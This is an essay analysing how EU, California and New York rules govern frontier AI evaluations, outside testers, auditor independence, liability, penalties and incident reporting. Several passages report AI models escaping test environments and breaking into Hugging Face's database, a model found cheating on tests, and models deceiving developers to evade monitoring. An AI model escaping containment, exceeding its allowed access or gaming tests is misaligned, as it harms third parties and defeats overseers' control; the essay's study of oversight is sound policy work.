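The history of SWE-bench Pro is a good reason to wait before making a particular test compulsory. OpenAI publicly recommended it in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation later that year. If a regulator had made it compulsory in the meantime, developers would have had to keep reporting scores on a test they knew was broken until the regulator amended the rule. A legal requirement would also give companies a stronger reason to train for the test. Vanschoren warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and that expert adversaries may get round them.

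Using different methods also has some value, because OpenAI's question sets and Anthropic's expert teams have different weaknesses, and a danger that one misses might show up in the other. If every developer used the same test, they would all share its weaknesses. The Code recognises that the best methods are still changing and aims to let providers develop better ones.

These objections are strong reasons not to make one test or pass mark compulsory, but they are much weaker against a common reporting format. A form on which developers had to state the model version, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts, the active safeguards and the source of the human baseline would have prevented the confusion over Astra's 99.9%. It would also remain useful when the tests changed, because developers will always have to make these choices.

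Even a reporting standard has drawbacks. Publishing every task would let developers train on the answers, and detailed descriptions of successful elicitation could help attackers. A public form would therefore have to leave out the tasks and the most sensitive methods, which regulators would receive in confidence. The EU already has confidential reporting to regulators for the Code's signatories. California and New York have public reporting, but neither state has prescribed a form for it.

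## Who checks the developers' evaluations?

A common reporting form would make developers' results easier to compare, but somebody would still have to check whether the results were right. Outsiders can do this in four ways, which uncover different faults. Take the invented EU provider whose model completed 76 of 200 hacking tasks (38%), against a threshold of 50%.

An official who reads the provider's report carefully may notice that the safety margin is missing or that the testers stopped each run too early, but has to take the 76 successes on trust.

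An auditor who reads logs and interviews staff might discover that the provider ran the test four times and reported only the lowest score, or that managers approved the release before the results came in. But this kind of process audit reveals little about whether the test was any good, because a company can follow a poor procedure perfectly.

A second team can rerun the test with the same tasks, prompts and tools. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the difference between two honest runs has a standard error of up to

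√2 × 3.4 ≈ 4.8

points, and a gap of more than about 10 points would need an explanation. A rerun can expose a false or lucky score. It also repeats any mistake in the test's design, such as a token limit too low for any model to succeed.

Finally, outsiders can test the model independently, using their own tasks and elicitation methods. This is the best way to find out whether the provider's test missed an ability altogether. It is also usually the most expensive check, and if the outsiders' score differs from the provider's, the difference may be hard to interpret because the tests were not the same.

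| Rule | Reading the report | Auditing the process | Rerunning the test | Testing independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The AI Office can demand documents | The Office can demand information about procedures | The Office may do this as part of its own evaluation | The Office may evaluate a model itself |
| EU Code (voluntary) | The Office receives the Model Report | Mostly left to the provider | No duty | Required before release, with two exemptions |
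| SB 53 (in force) | The public and state officials receive summaries | No duty | No duty | No duty, but the developer must disclose how far third parties took part |
| RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | The public and state officials receive summaries | No duty | No duty | No duty, but the same disclosure |

At least once a year, a signatory to the Code must itself assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The Code doesn't expressly require the signatory to send the result to the AI Office, although the Office can ask for records of its processes and key decisions. Measure 8.1 also requires someone to give the signatory's board assurance that its risk management works, with outside help "as appropriate".

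### Outside testers under the EU's Code

In November 2026, Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act requires a provider with a very capable model to use outside experts to test it (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). But Article 55 of the Act only requires a provider to evaluate its model, and doesn't mention outside experts.

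The explicit duty to have outsiders test a model is in Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which only signatories have promised to follow. A provider that refused to sign, such as Meta, could argue that tests by its own staff are enough. The Commission would then have to show that the "state of the art" in Article 55 of the EU AI Act includes testing by outsiders.

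Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own team. Independence means that they don't depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management. They must also:

- know the risk in question and have experience of testing models
- have proper information security
- agree to protect the provider's commercial secrets, if they need access to them.

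The provider must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, by the same standards as for its own testers, including the guideline of 20 business days. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' consent. Without this rule, the provider could learn the evaluators' tasks and train its next model to pass them.

A provider may go ahead without outside testers in two cases. The first is when its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the second case, the provider has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

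That allowance could change a decision. In one of the invented cases above, a score of 34% plus a margin of 15 points came to 49%, just below the 50% tier. If the provider added 2 points because nobody outside the company had tested the model, the total would be 51%, and the provider would have to treat the model as having reached the tier. But the Code doesn't specify how much to add, so a provider could decide that half a point was enough and stay below the tier.

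The second exemption also gives a provider some reason to search badly for outside evaluators. A company that offered a low fee, or announced its call at the busiest time of year, might attract nobody suitable. The AI Office can check for this, because a provider that used no outside evaluators must explain in its Model Report why it qualified for an exemption. The Office would then have to judge whether the search was serious, probably after the model had gone on sale.

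Timing is a problem even for a provider that wants outside testers. Twenty business days for the call and twenty for the testing add up to eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. Few companies will delay a finished model that long, so outsiders will often test an unfinished version. The provider will then have to show that the results still apply to the version it sells.

The provider must attach any reports from the evaluators to its Model Report and explain why it chose those evaluators. The evaluators can tell the Office directly what access and resources they received, which makes it harder for a provider to exaggerate how thorough the outside testing was. If the evaluators conclude that the model is too dangerous to release, the provider doesn't have to agree with them.

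### Access after release

Measure 3.5 lets outsiders keep testing a model once it is on the market. For each risk, the provider must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to any written reasoning these versions produce. Models that count as "similarly safe or safer" are again exempt. The provider can offer access over the internet, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies.

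The same measure bars the provider from taking legal action against evaluators or cutting off their access because of their testing or what they publish, as long as they follow certain rules. For example, they may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the provider's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

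The American statutes have no equivalent to this right to publish. Its weakness is that the provider decides which evaluators get access. The provider must publish suitable criteria for judging applications, but it writes and applies those criteria itself and decides what number of evaluators is adequate. It may also give fewer evaluators access to the version without safeguards. That restriction is reasonable because a model that helps with any request is dangerous if misused, but the same discretion would let a provider reject its most persistent critics.

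### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office doesn't have to rely on the evaluators that a provider picks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Office gained on 2 August 2026.

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information, such as Model Reports and technical documentation.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.
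3. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before using the second or third power, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a provider that had tested its model poorly might commit to new outside tests.

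As Christoph explains, the Office can evaluate a model only when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel has issued a qualified alert about systemic risks. Suppose a provider answers every question fully, and its answers show a careful test with a reassuring result that happens to be wrong. The provider would say that this information is sufficient. The Office could reply that it can't judge compliance from a score it can't verify. That seems the better argument, because otherwise the Office would be least able to evaluate a model when the errors were most convincing.

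The panel's alerts offer a way round this difficulty. The panel has 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. If members learned of a new elicitation method that made a supposedly harmless model good at hacking, they could alert the Office without waiting for the provider to reassess the model. But the panel needs evidence to act, and much of it is in confidential Model Reports or inside the companies.

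The Office has also launched a confidential tool through which people who work with AI providers can report violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on somebody else's model. An employee who knew that a provider had discarded an alarming result could report it through the confidential tool, and the Office would then know which documents to ask for.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

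Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that an official complained in March, before the Office could compel providers to answer, that the larger ones were hesitant to share information. The Office still prefers to talk first. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where these aren't sufficient.

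The AI Office used the first of those powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety and outside testing, and sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright and training data.

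Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes these requests to model providers as legally binding, although a company may leave a simple request unanswered for some other matters under the AI Act. Whether the requests are binding hasn't mattered so far. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* quotes Virkkunen as saying that all the companies had replied and that the Office was analysing their answers.

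On 6 November, the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Virkkunen said the Office lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If she is right, a regulator can be badly informed even when companies report honestly.

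In November, Virkkunen said that investigations could still follow the requests for information, though some news outlets have described these steps as an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), for example, announced in October that the EU was "investigating" the two companies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

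The companies may also dispute whether the Office can look into these incidents. Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but says they do once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. That position fits poorly with Article 55, whose duty to mitigate covers risks that arise from a model's development, and with the Code, which requires signatories to test during training. If the Office could act only after a release or an escape, it couldn't check most evaluations while they could still help prevent harm.

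There is no public sign that the Office has evaluated a model under Article 92, but it is preparing to do so. According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and the French national testing laboratory LNE will develop evaluations of hacking ability for the Office and carry out technical assessments on demand. A separate Commission tender includes a part on testing the safety and security of AI agents.

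These contracts give the Office skills it would struggle to recruit, but the testers may not be fully independent. Two of the consortium's three members are consultancies, whose clients presumably include companies that buy or resell the models the consortium would test. ITPro also suggests the work could lead to compulsory audits before a model goes on sale in the EU. That would need new rules, because the Act gives the Office no role in approving models before release.

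McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises it on testing. Before the new team launched, Christoph described the unit for models with systemic risk as small and the pool of outsiders qualified to evaluate those models as "thinner still". He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

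### What the American states can check

SB 53 requires developers to disclose any third-party involvement in their assessments, but it doesn't require such involvement. The disclosure may still put some pressure on developers, since customers and journalists can see which companies involve outsiders.

State officials mostly read what developers send them, and California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review the summaries of risk from internal use. DIGIT, the office within New York's Department of Financial Services, will have somewhat stronger powers from 1 January 2027. It could make reporting rules that require every developer to name its outside testers and describe their access. But none of the powers described earlier would let it enter a company and test a model.

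Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of developers from 2028. An annual audit is well suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but developers now release several models a year, so it is a poor way to check individual test results in time. For example, an auditor reviewing a March decision in December may be looking at a model the company has already replaced.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom of California signed two laws regulating auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, as a law firm explains in a summary on Mondaq, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

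AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. They must meet these conditions, among others:

- They can't have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
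- They can't evaluate their own earlier work.
- They can't assign somebody who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.
- Their report must describe the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organisation". To qualify, an auditor must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and knows which measurements and methods to use. It must then report every year on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. Developers have a legal incentive to hire such an organisation, because if somebody sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

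The two laws fit SB 53 quite well, because an auditor could check whether a developer had followed its own framework. But the definition of a covered audit concerns controls and processes, so an outside laboratory that only measured how well a model can hack might not be conducting one. The independence rules in AB 1405 might then not apply to that laboratory, even though its results would matter most for a capability threshold.

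Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September, requires the agency to publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027 and brings the register forward to 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December. The order's more ambitious ideas are only proposals. Newsom asked experts whether verification organisations should work on site at frontier developers, and whether they should verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

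The experts responded in November by proposing that the state require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. CalMatters reports that the state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had predicted in February that audit rules could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In Congress, the Frontier Act, which is also only a bill, would make testing a federal requirement.

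### Testing that no law requires

Most outside testing so far has been voluntary. The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its simulated networks, although no British statute obliges developers to cooperate with it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, does similar work. Under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release. METR and companies such as Irregular also test models by arrangement with the developers.

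Tests by outsiders can uncover problems that a developer's own report might not mention, such as the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. But when access is voluntary, developers can end it, delay it or limit it to certain versions of a model. They also choose which models outsiders see, so readers can't infer how dangerous a model is from the lack of an outside report.

After the summer's escapes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September 2026 to accepting "embedded" evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period instead of receiving a nearly finished model for a few weeks. The evaluator could watch the developer choose its tests, see results that never reach a system card, and examine models in internal use. Embedding could also give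 outsiders the deep access that METR thinks they need to detect when a model evades monitoring.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

European officials are also considering embedding evaluators inside AI developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an AI Office workshop on the subject, and Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The proposals differ in whom the evaluators would answer to. An EU official inside OpenAI would have a legal duty to report to the Commission, while an evaluator invited by OpenAI would have only the duties in their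 contract.

### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

A developer usually chooses its evaluator, signs a contract with it and decides what the evaluator may see. The evaluator then has to judge a company whose cooperation it will need for the next model. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers.

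Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from others. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she describes evaluators who feel they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in, and asks what they are avoiding saying. This pressure is hard to prove because evaluators can give in to it without falsifying anything, for example by dropping a line of inquiry, describing a result as "preliminary" or agreeing that a worrying finding needs another month of work.

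Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could take their business elsewhere, so a strict agency risked losing customers. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

A pool would remove the direct payment, but that may not be enough. Saurous was concerned that developers should "want to continue to work with us", and even an evaluator that receives no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased model without safeguards. If developers kept control of access in a pooled system, they could deny it to a strict evaluator, even though the evaluator would keep its income.

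In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that a company admit several groups and give each the same access as its own safety staff. No group could then protect its position by keeping quiet about a finding, because another might publish it.

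The rules only partly protect evaluators' independence from developers. AB 1405 bars interests that would impair an auditor's objectivity, but it lets the company choose its auditor. The Code's definition excludes evaluators who depend financially on the provider. A fee presumably creates such dependence if it makes up enough of the evaluator's income. If only a handful of developers buy these services, a specialised firm could easily get a third of its revenue from one of them.

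Evaluators' freedom to publish is better protected after a model's release than before it. The 30-business-day limit in Measure 3.5 applies to evaluators who test a model already on the market. Under the Code, those who test it beforehand keep control over publishing their findings, but only within existing duties of confidentiality. A provider could therefore use the contract to determine much of what they may publish, and the AI Office might receive a critical report that the public never sees.

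Making outside tests compulsory might not improve them. Bauer-Kahan fears that without a legal requirement, companies will test only to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that organisations will do the minimum once assessments are required, and that assessors will then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both can be right, because a legal duty probably improves the worst companies most but might make the best ones less open, unless it covers the quality of testers' access as well as whether a test takes place.

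### Should the state assign the evaluators?

California's expert panel recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own. A developer might then notify the state that a model was nearly ready, and officials would pick a licensed evaluator with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The evaluator would have little to gain from pleasing the developer, because its next assignment would come from the state. If the law also required the developer to grant access, the developer could no longer shut out an evaluator that had criticised it.

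Cost is one objection, and invented figures can give a rough idea of its size. Suppose five specialists at $1,500 a day each spend 20 business days testing a model for one risk, which costs $150,000. They also run one long hacking simulation 96 times, using 100 million tokens each time. At $5 per million tokens, this adds $48,000. Testing for four risks at about $200,000 each would cost $800,000 per model. A developer that released three models a year would pay $2.4 million, or roughly 0.5% of revenues of $500 million, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin. Real costs could be several times higher, especially with a laboratory trial. Even so, the fee would probably burden such a company less than a month's delay to a product.

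The security objection is more serious. An evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and every additional organisation with access to one is another target for thieves. Evaluators can also make mistakes. Punto Informatico reports that when Virkkunen addressed the Scientific Panel in October, she listed independent organisations that test models among those that had lost control of AI agents. A developer that picks its own evaluator can inspect the evaluator's security first, but if the state assigns the evaluator, the developer has to trust the state's inspection.

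Officials could reduce this risk by making security a condition of the licence and having the evaluators work on the developer's premises, so that the model never leaves the building. The developer could also have a right to object to an evaluator on security grounds, with the state deciding whether the objection was justified. However, working on site makes it easier for the developer to watch what the evaluators try.

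Finding enough specialists may be the hardest problem. Suppose eight developers each release three models a year and each model needs tests for four risks. If each of these 96 evaluations takes five people 20 days, the total is 9,600 working days a year, or about 44 full-time specialists working 220 days each. A state could perhaps find that many, but releases aren't evenly spaced. If a quarter of the evaluations fell in the same month, it would need 120 people at once, and the virologists among them couldn't run the cybersecurity tests.

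The state would then have to delay releases, allow them without outside tests, or accept less qualified evaluators. Each option has drawbacks that are largely hidden today because developers decide which models outsiders test. The shortage also weakens the case for having officials assign evaluators. If only two teams in the country can test a model's ability to help with a pathogen, it matters less whether the company or an official chooses between them.

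California could begin with a narrower rule that assigns evaluators only for models that a developer places just below one of its own thresholds. Developers are most tempted to find a favourable tester for these models, and a second opinion is most likely to change their legal duties. But to identify these models, officials would need the actual scores, which SB 53 doesn't clearly require developers to publish.

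## What happens when an evaluation is wrong, missing or ignored?

When an outside tester finds a dangerous ability that a developer failed to report, the developer may have tested carefully and been wrong, never run the relevant test, or seen an alarming result and released the model anyway. The EU can fine a provider in all three cases if it was at least negligent. In California, and in New York from 1 January 2027, whether the developer broke the law depends mostly on what it promised in its framework and what it told the public.

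### An honest mistake

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability, gets a score below its threshold and releases the model without filters. Six months later, researchers show that the model could have passed the threshold if the testers had given it a larger computing budget.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an evaluation to reflect the state of the art, and an evaluation can meet that standard and still be wrong. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. To prove that a wrong evaluation was negligent, it would have to show that a competent provider would have known better, for instance because AISI had already published its finding that testing with small budgets understates hacking ability. If that research appeared only after the release, negligence would be hard to prove. But a signatory of the Code that left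 its Model Report unchanged after the research appeared would no longer be making an honest mistake. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk without proving fault, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model raises serious and substantiated concern.

An honest developer may be in a weaker position in California. Section 22757.15 of SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and doesn't mention intent or negligence. If the framework promised filters for any model with the ability, not just for one that reached a certain test score, the Attorney General would have to prove that the framework made this promise, that the model had the ability and that the filters were missing, but not that the developer knew about the ability. The developer's honesty would probably reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on the severity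 of the violation. New York's RAISE Act also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so the framework's wording would matter there too.

### What a developer may say about its tests

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

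The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely believed three multiple-choice questions had shown its model to be safe would have acted in good faith, but not reasonably. Even a developer that ran an excellent test can't claim good faith if its managers knew of a later result that contradicted it.

In the invented biology study from the section on California and New York, for example, the developer measured an uplift of 13 percentage points, below its threshold of 15, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 25. A researcher then measured 21 points with a version of the model that she had trained further.

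- "We measured an uplift of 13 points, which is below our threshold." This is true. The Attorney General would have to argue that it misleads readers because it leaves out the range and the second experiment. The developer would answer that the second experiment tested a different version.
- "The model does not give novices meaningful help." This is much harder to defend, because the developer's own study found some help and couldn't rule out a lot more.
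- "Independent experts confirmed our result." If no such experts existed, this is simply false, and the developer could hardly have believed it in good faith.

The ban, like the duty to comply with a framework, gives lawyers a reason to prefer bland wording. A developer that publishes its sample size, uncertainty and awkward results makes more statements that could be wrong, but it is also less likely to mislead readers.

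SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a transparency report when new evidence contradicts it. The developer could argue that the statement was reasonable when made. That argument gets weaker if the developer repeats the claim to customers after learning of the error, and perhaps also if it leaves the old report on its website without noting the error.

The good-faith defence covers only these statements. It doesn't excuse a developer from complying with its framework or reporting an incident.

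### A test that nobody ran

A missing evaluation is the easiest of the three cases to prove in the EU. Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, so the Commission only has to show that the provider had such a model and didn't evaluate it properly. The Commission can demand the records, and intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is a separate ground for a fine.

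To act against a developer for skipping a test, the attorney general in California or New York would first have to find that the developer had promised to run it. A developer that promises in its framework to run a laboratory study before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but a developer whose framework never mentions laboratory studies does not. A developer that published a claim to have run a study it hadn't run would also have made a false statement.

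Outsiders can do some of this work by comparing a framework with the reports that follow. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, complained again in September 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

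OpenAI could have completed the assessments without publishing them. That might still violate SB 53, which penalises large developers for failing to publish a required document as well as for breaking their frameworks. The Attorney General would need the company's internal records to find out whether it had done the assessments.

### A result that the developer ignored

A provider that knows about a dangerous result and releases the model without adequate safeguards can hardly claim it made an honest mistake. If it signed the Code, it has broken its commitment to proceed only when the risks are acceptable. The Commission would base a fine on the Act's duty to mitigate, and could use the provider's own score and framework as evidence that it acted intentionally.

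Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to prove that the developer promised to act if the model reached a certain level, that the model reached it, and that the developer didn't act. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that one ambiguous line can make the promise itself hard to prove.

The second step can be just as difficult. In July 2026, Nolan reported in Fortune that AI safety experts thought the models behind that month's attack on Hugging Face may have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. To obtain a penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that the models met OpenAI's definition and that the promised pause was part of its framework under California law. OpenAI's statement in August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra doesn't establish either point.

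A large developer can ignore a result without breaching SB 53 if it made no promise about that result in its framework. It must still summarise its assessments when it releases the model, and it may not mislead anyone about them.

| Case | EU | California, and New York from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A breach if the test fell short of the state of the art; a fine requires at least negligence | A breach if the framework promised safeguards for the ability itself; usually none if it referred only to a test score |
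| Test never run | A breach of the duty to evaluate | A breach if the framework promised the test |
| Result ignored | A breach if the provider failed to mitigate a systemic risk | A breach if the framework promised to act on such a result |

### Penalties

The maximum penalties differ far more than the duties do.

| Place | Who enforces | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
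| California | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The two EU figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code.

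The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenues of $500 million, the level at which most duties begin, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. If safeguards would delay a release by a month, a company that cared only about money might prefer the penalty. But SB 53 doesn't define a "violation", so the Attorney General could argue that releasing three models without promised safeguards was three violations, or that each broken promise counts separately.

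Morrison Foerster reports that the March 2026 amendment cut New York's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. If a large developer operates without a current disclosure statement, DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act, can separately charge it $1,000 a day plus any unpaid contributions to the office's costs.

SB 53 penalizes only large developers. A frontier developer with revenues of $400 million falls below the revenue threshold for that category. It must still report critical safety incidents and may not lie about catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General would need another law to punish it for breaking these rules. SB 53 does not expressly let a court stop a release, and only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties. New York's Act also gives private individuals no right to sue.

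### How employees can expose a breach

Outsiders can see that a transparency report is vague, but usually only someone inside the company knows that managers discarded a result. California's SB 53 therefore protects "covered employees", the staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't mention reports to journalists.

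Large developers must also have an internal channel for employees to report anonymously. The company must give the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses.

If a company dismisses an employee who made a report, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating, and that order stays in effect during an appeal.

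A sales engineer who comes across an alarming score probably isn't a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law may still protect her if she reports a breach of the law, but it would help her less if the company had broken no law and had only set its threshold far too high. A covered employee could report that threshold as a danger to the public.

Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law for whistleblower protection. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches, and people can send these reports to the AI Office through its confidential tool.

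### Incident reports as a backstop

When an evaluation misses a capability, the first sign of that capability may be an accident or an attack, which the developer may have to report.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". For its signatories, the Code turns this into deadlines that start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

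| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's parameters or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
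| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |

Both states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly may discover an incident late and still report it on time. New York's "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder to delay the deadline by keeping an investigation open, but it doesn't help if the developer wasn't monitoring the model.

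The American definition is also narrow. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

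Suppose a model was judged harmless after hacking tests, but then helps criminals do $100 million of damage to a company. No one is injured, and the model doesn't deceive its developer. The tests were badly wrong, but the developer probably wouldn't have to report the attack to California, because the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a reportable incident?

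In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated, according to City & State PA (2026). The models got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

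Nobody is reported to have died or been injured, so the first and third definitions don't fit. The second is closer, because SB 53's list of catastrophic events includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The attack was of the right kind but apparently fell far short of the required scale. It seems better to read the definition as requiring harm on that scale, since a risk of more than $1 billion in damage has hardly "materialised" when the damage was far smaller. One could argue, though, that any harm counts if it comes from a risk that *might* have become catastrophic.

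The remaining possibility is deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as quoted by Common Dreams, but the exclusion for evaluations doesn't necessarily apply. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking. OpenAI could reply that rewarding a model for finding flaws also encourages it to find flaws in its own containment, but that argument is weak if the containment was meant to hold.

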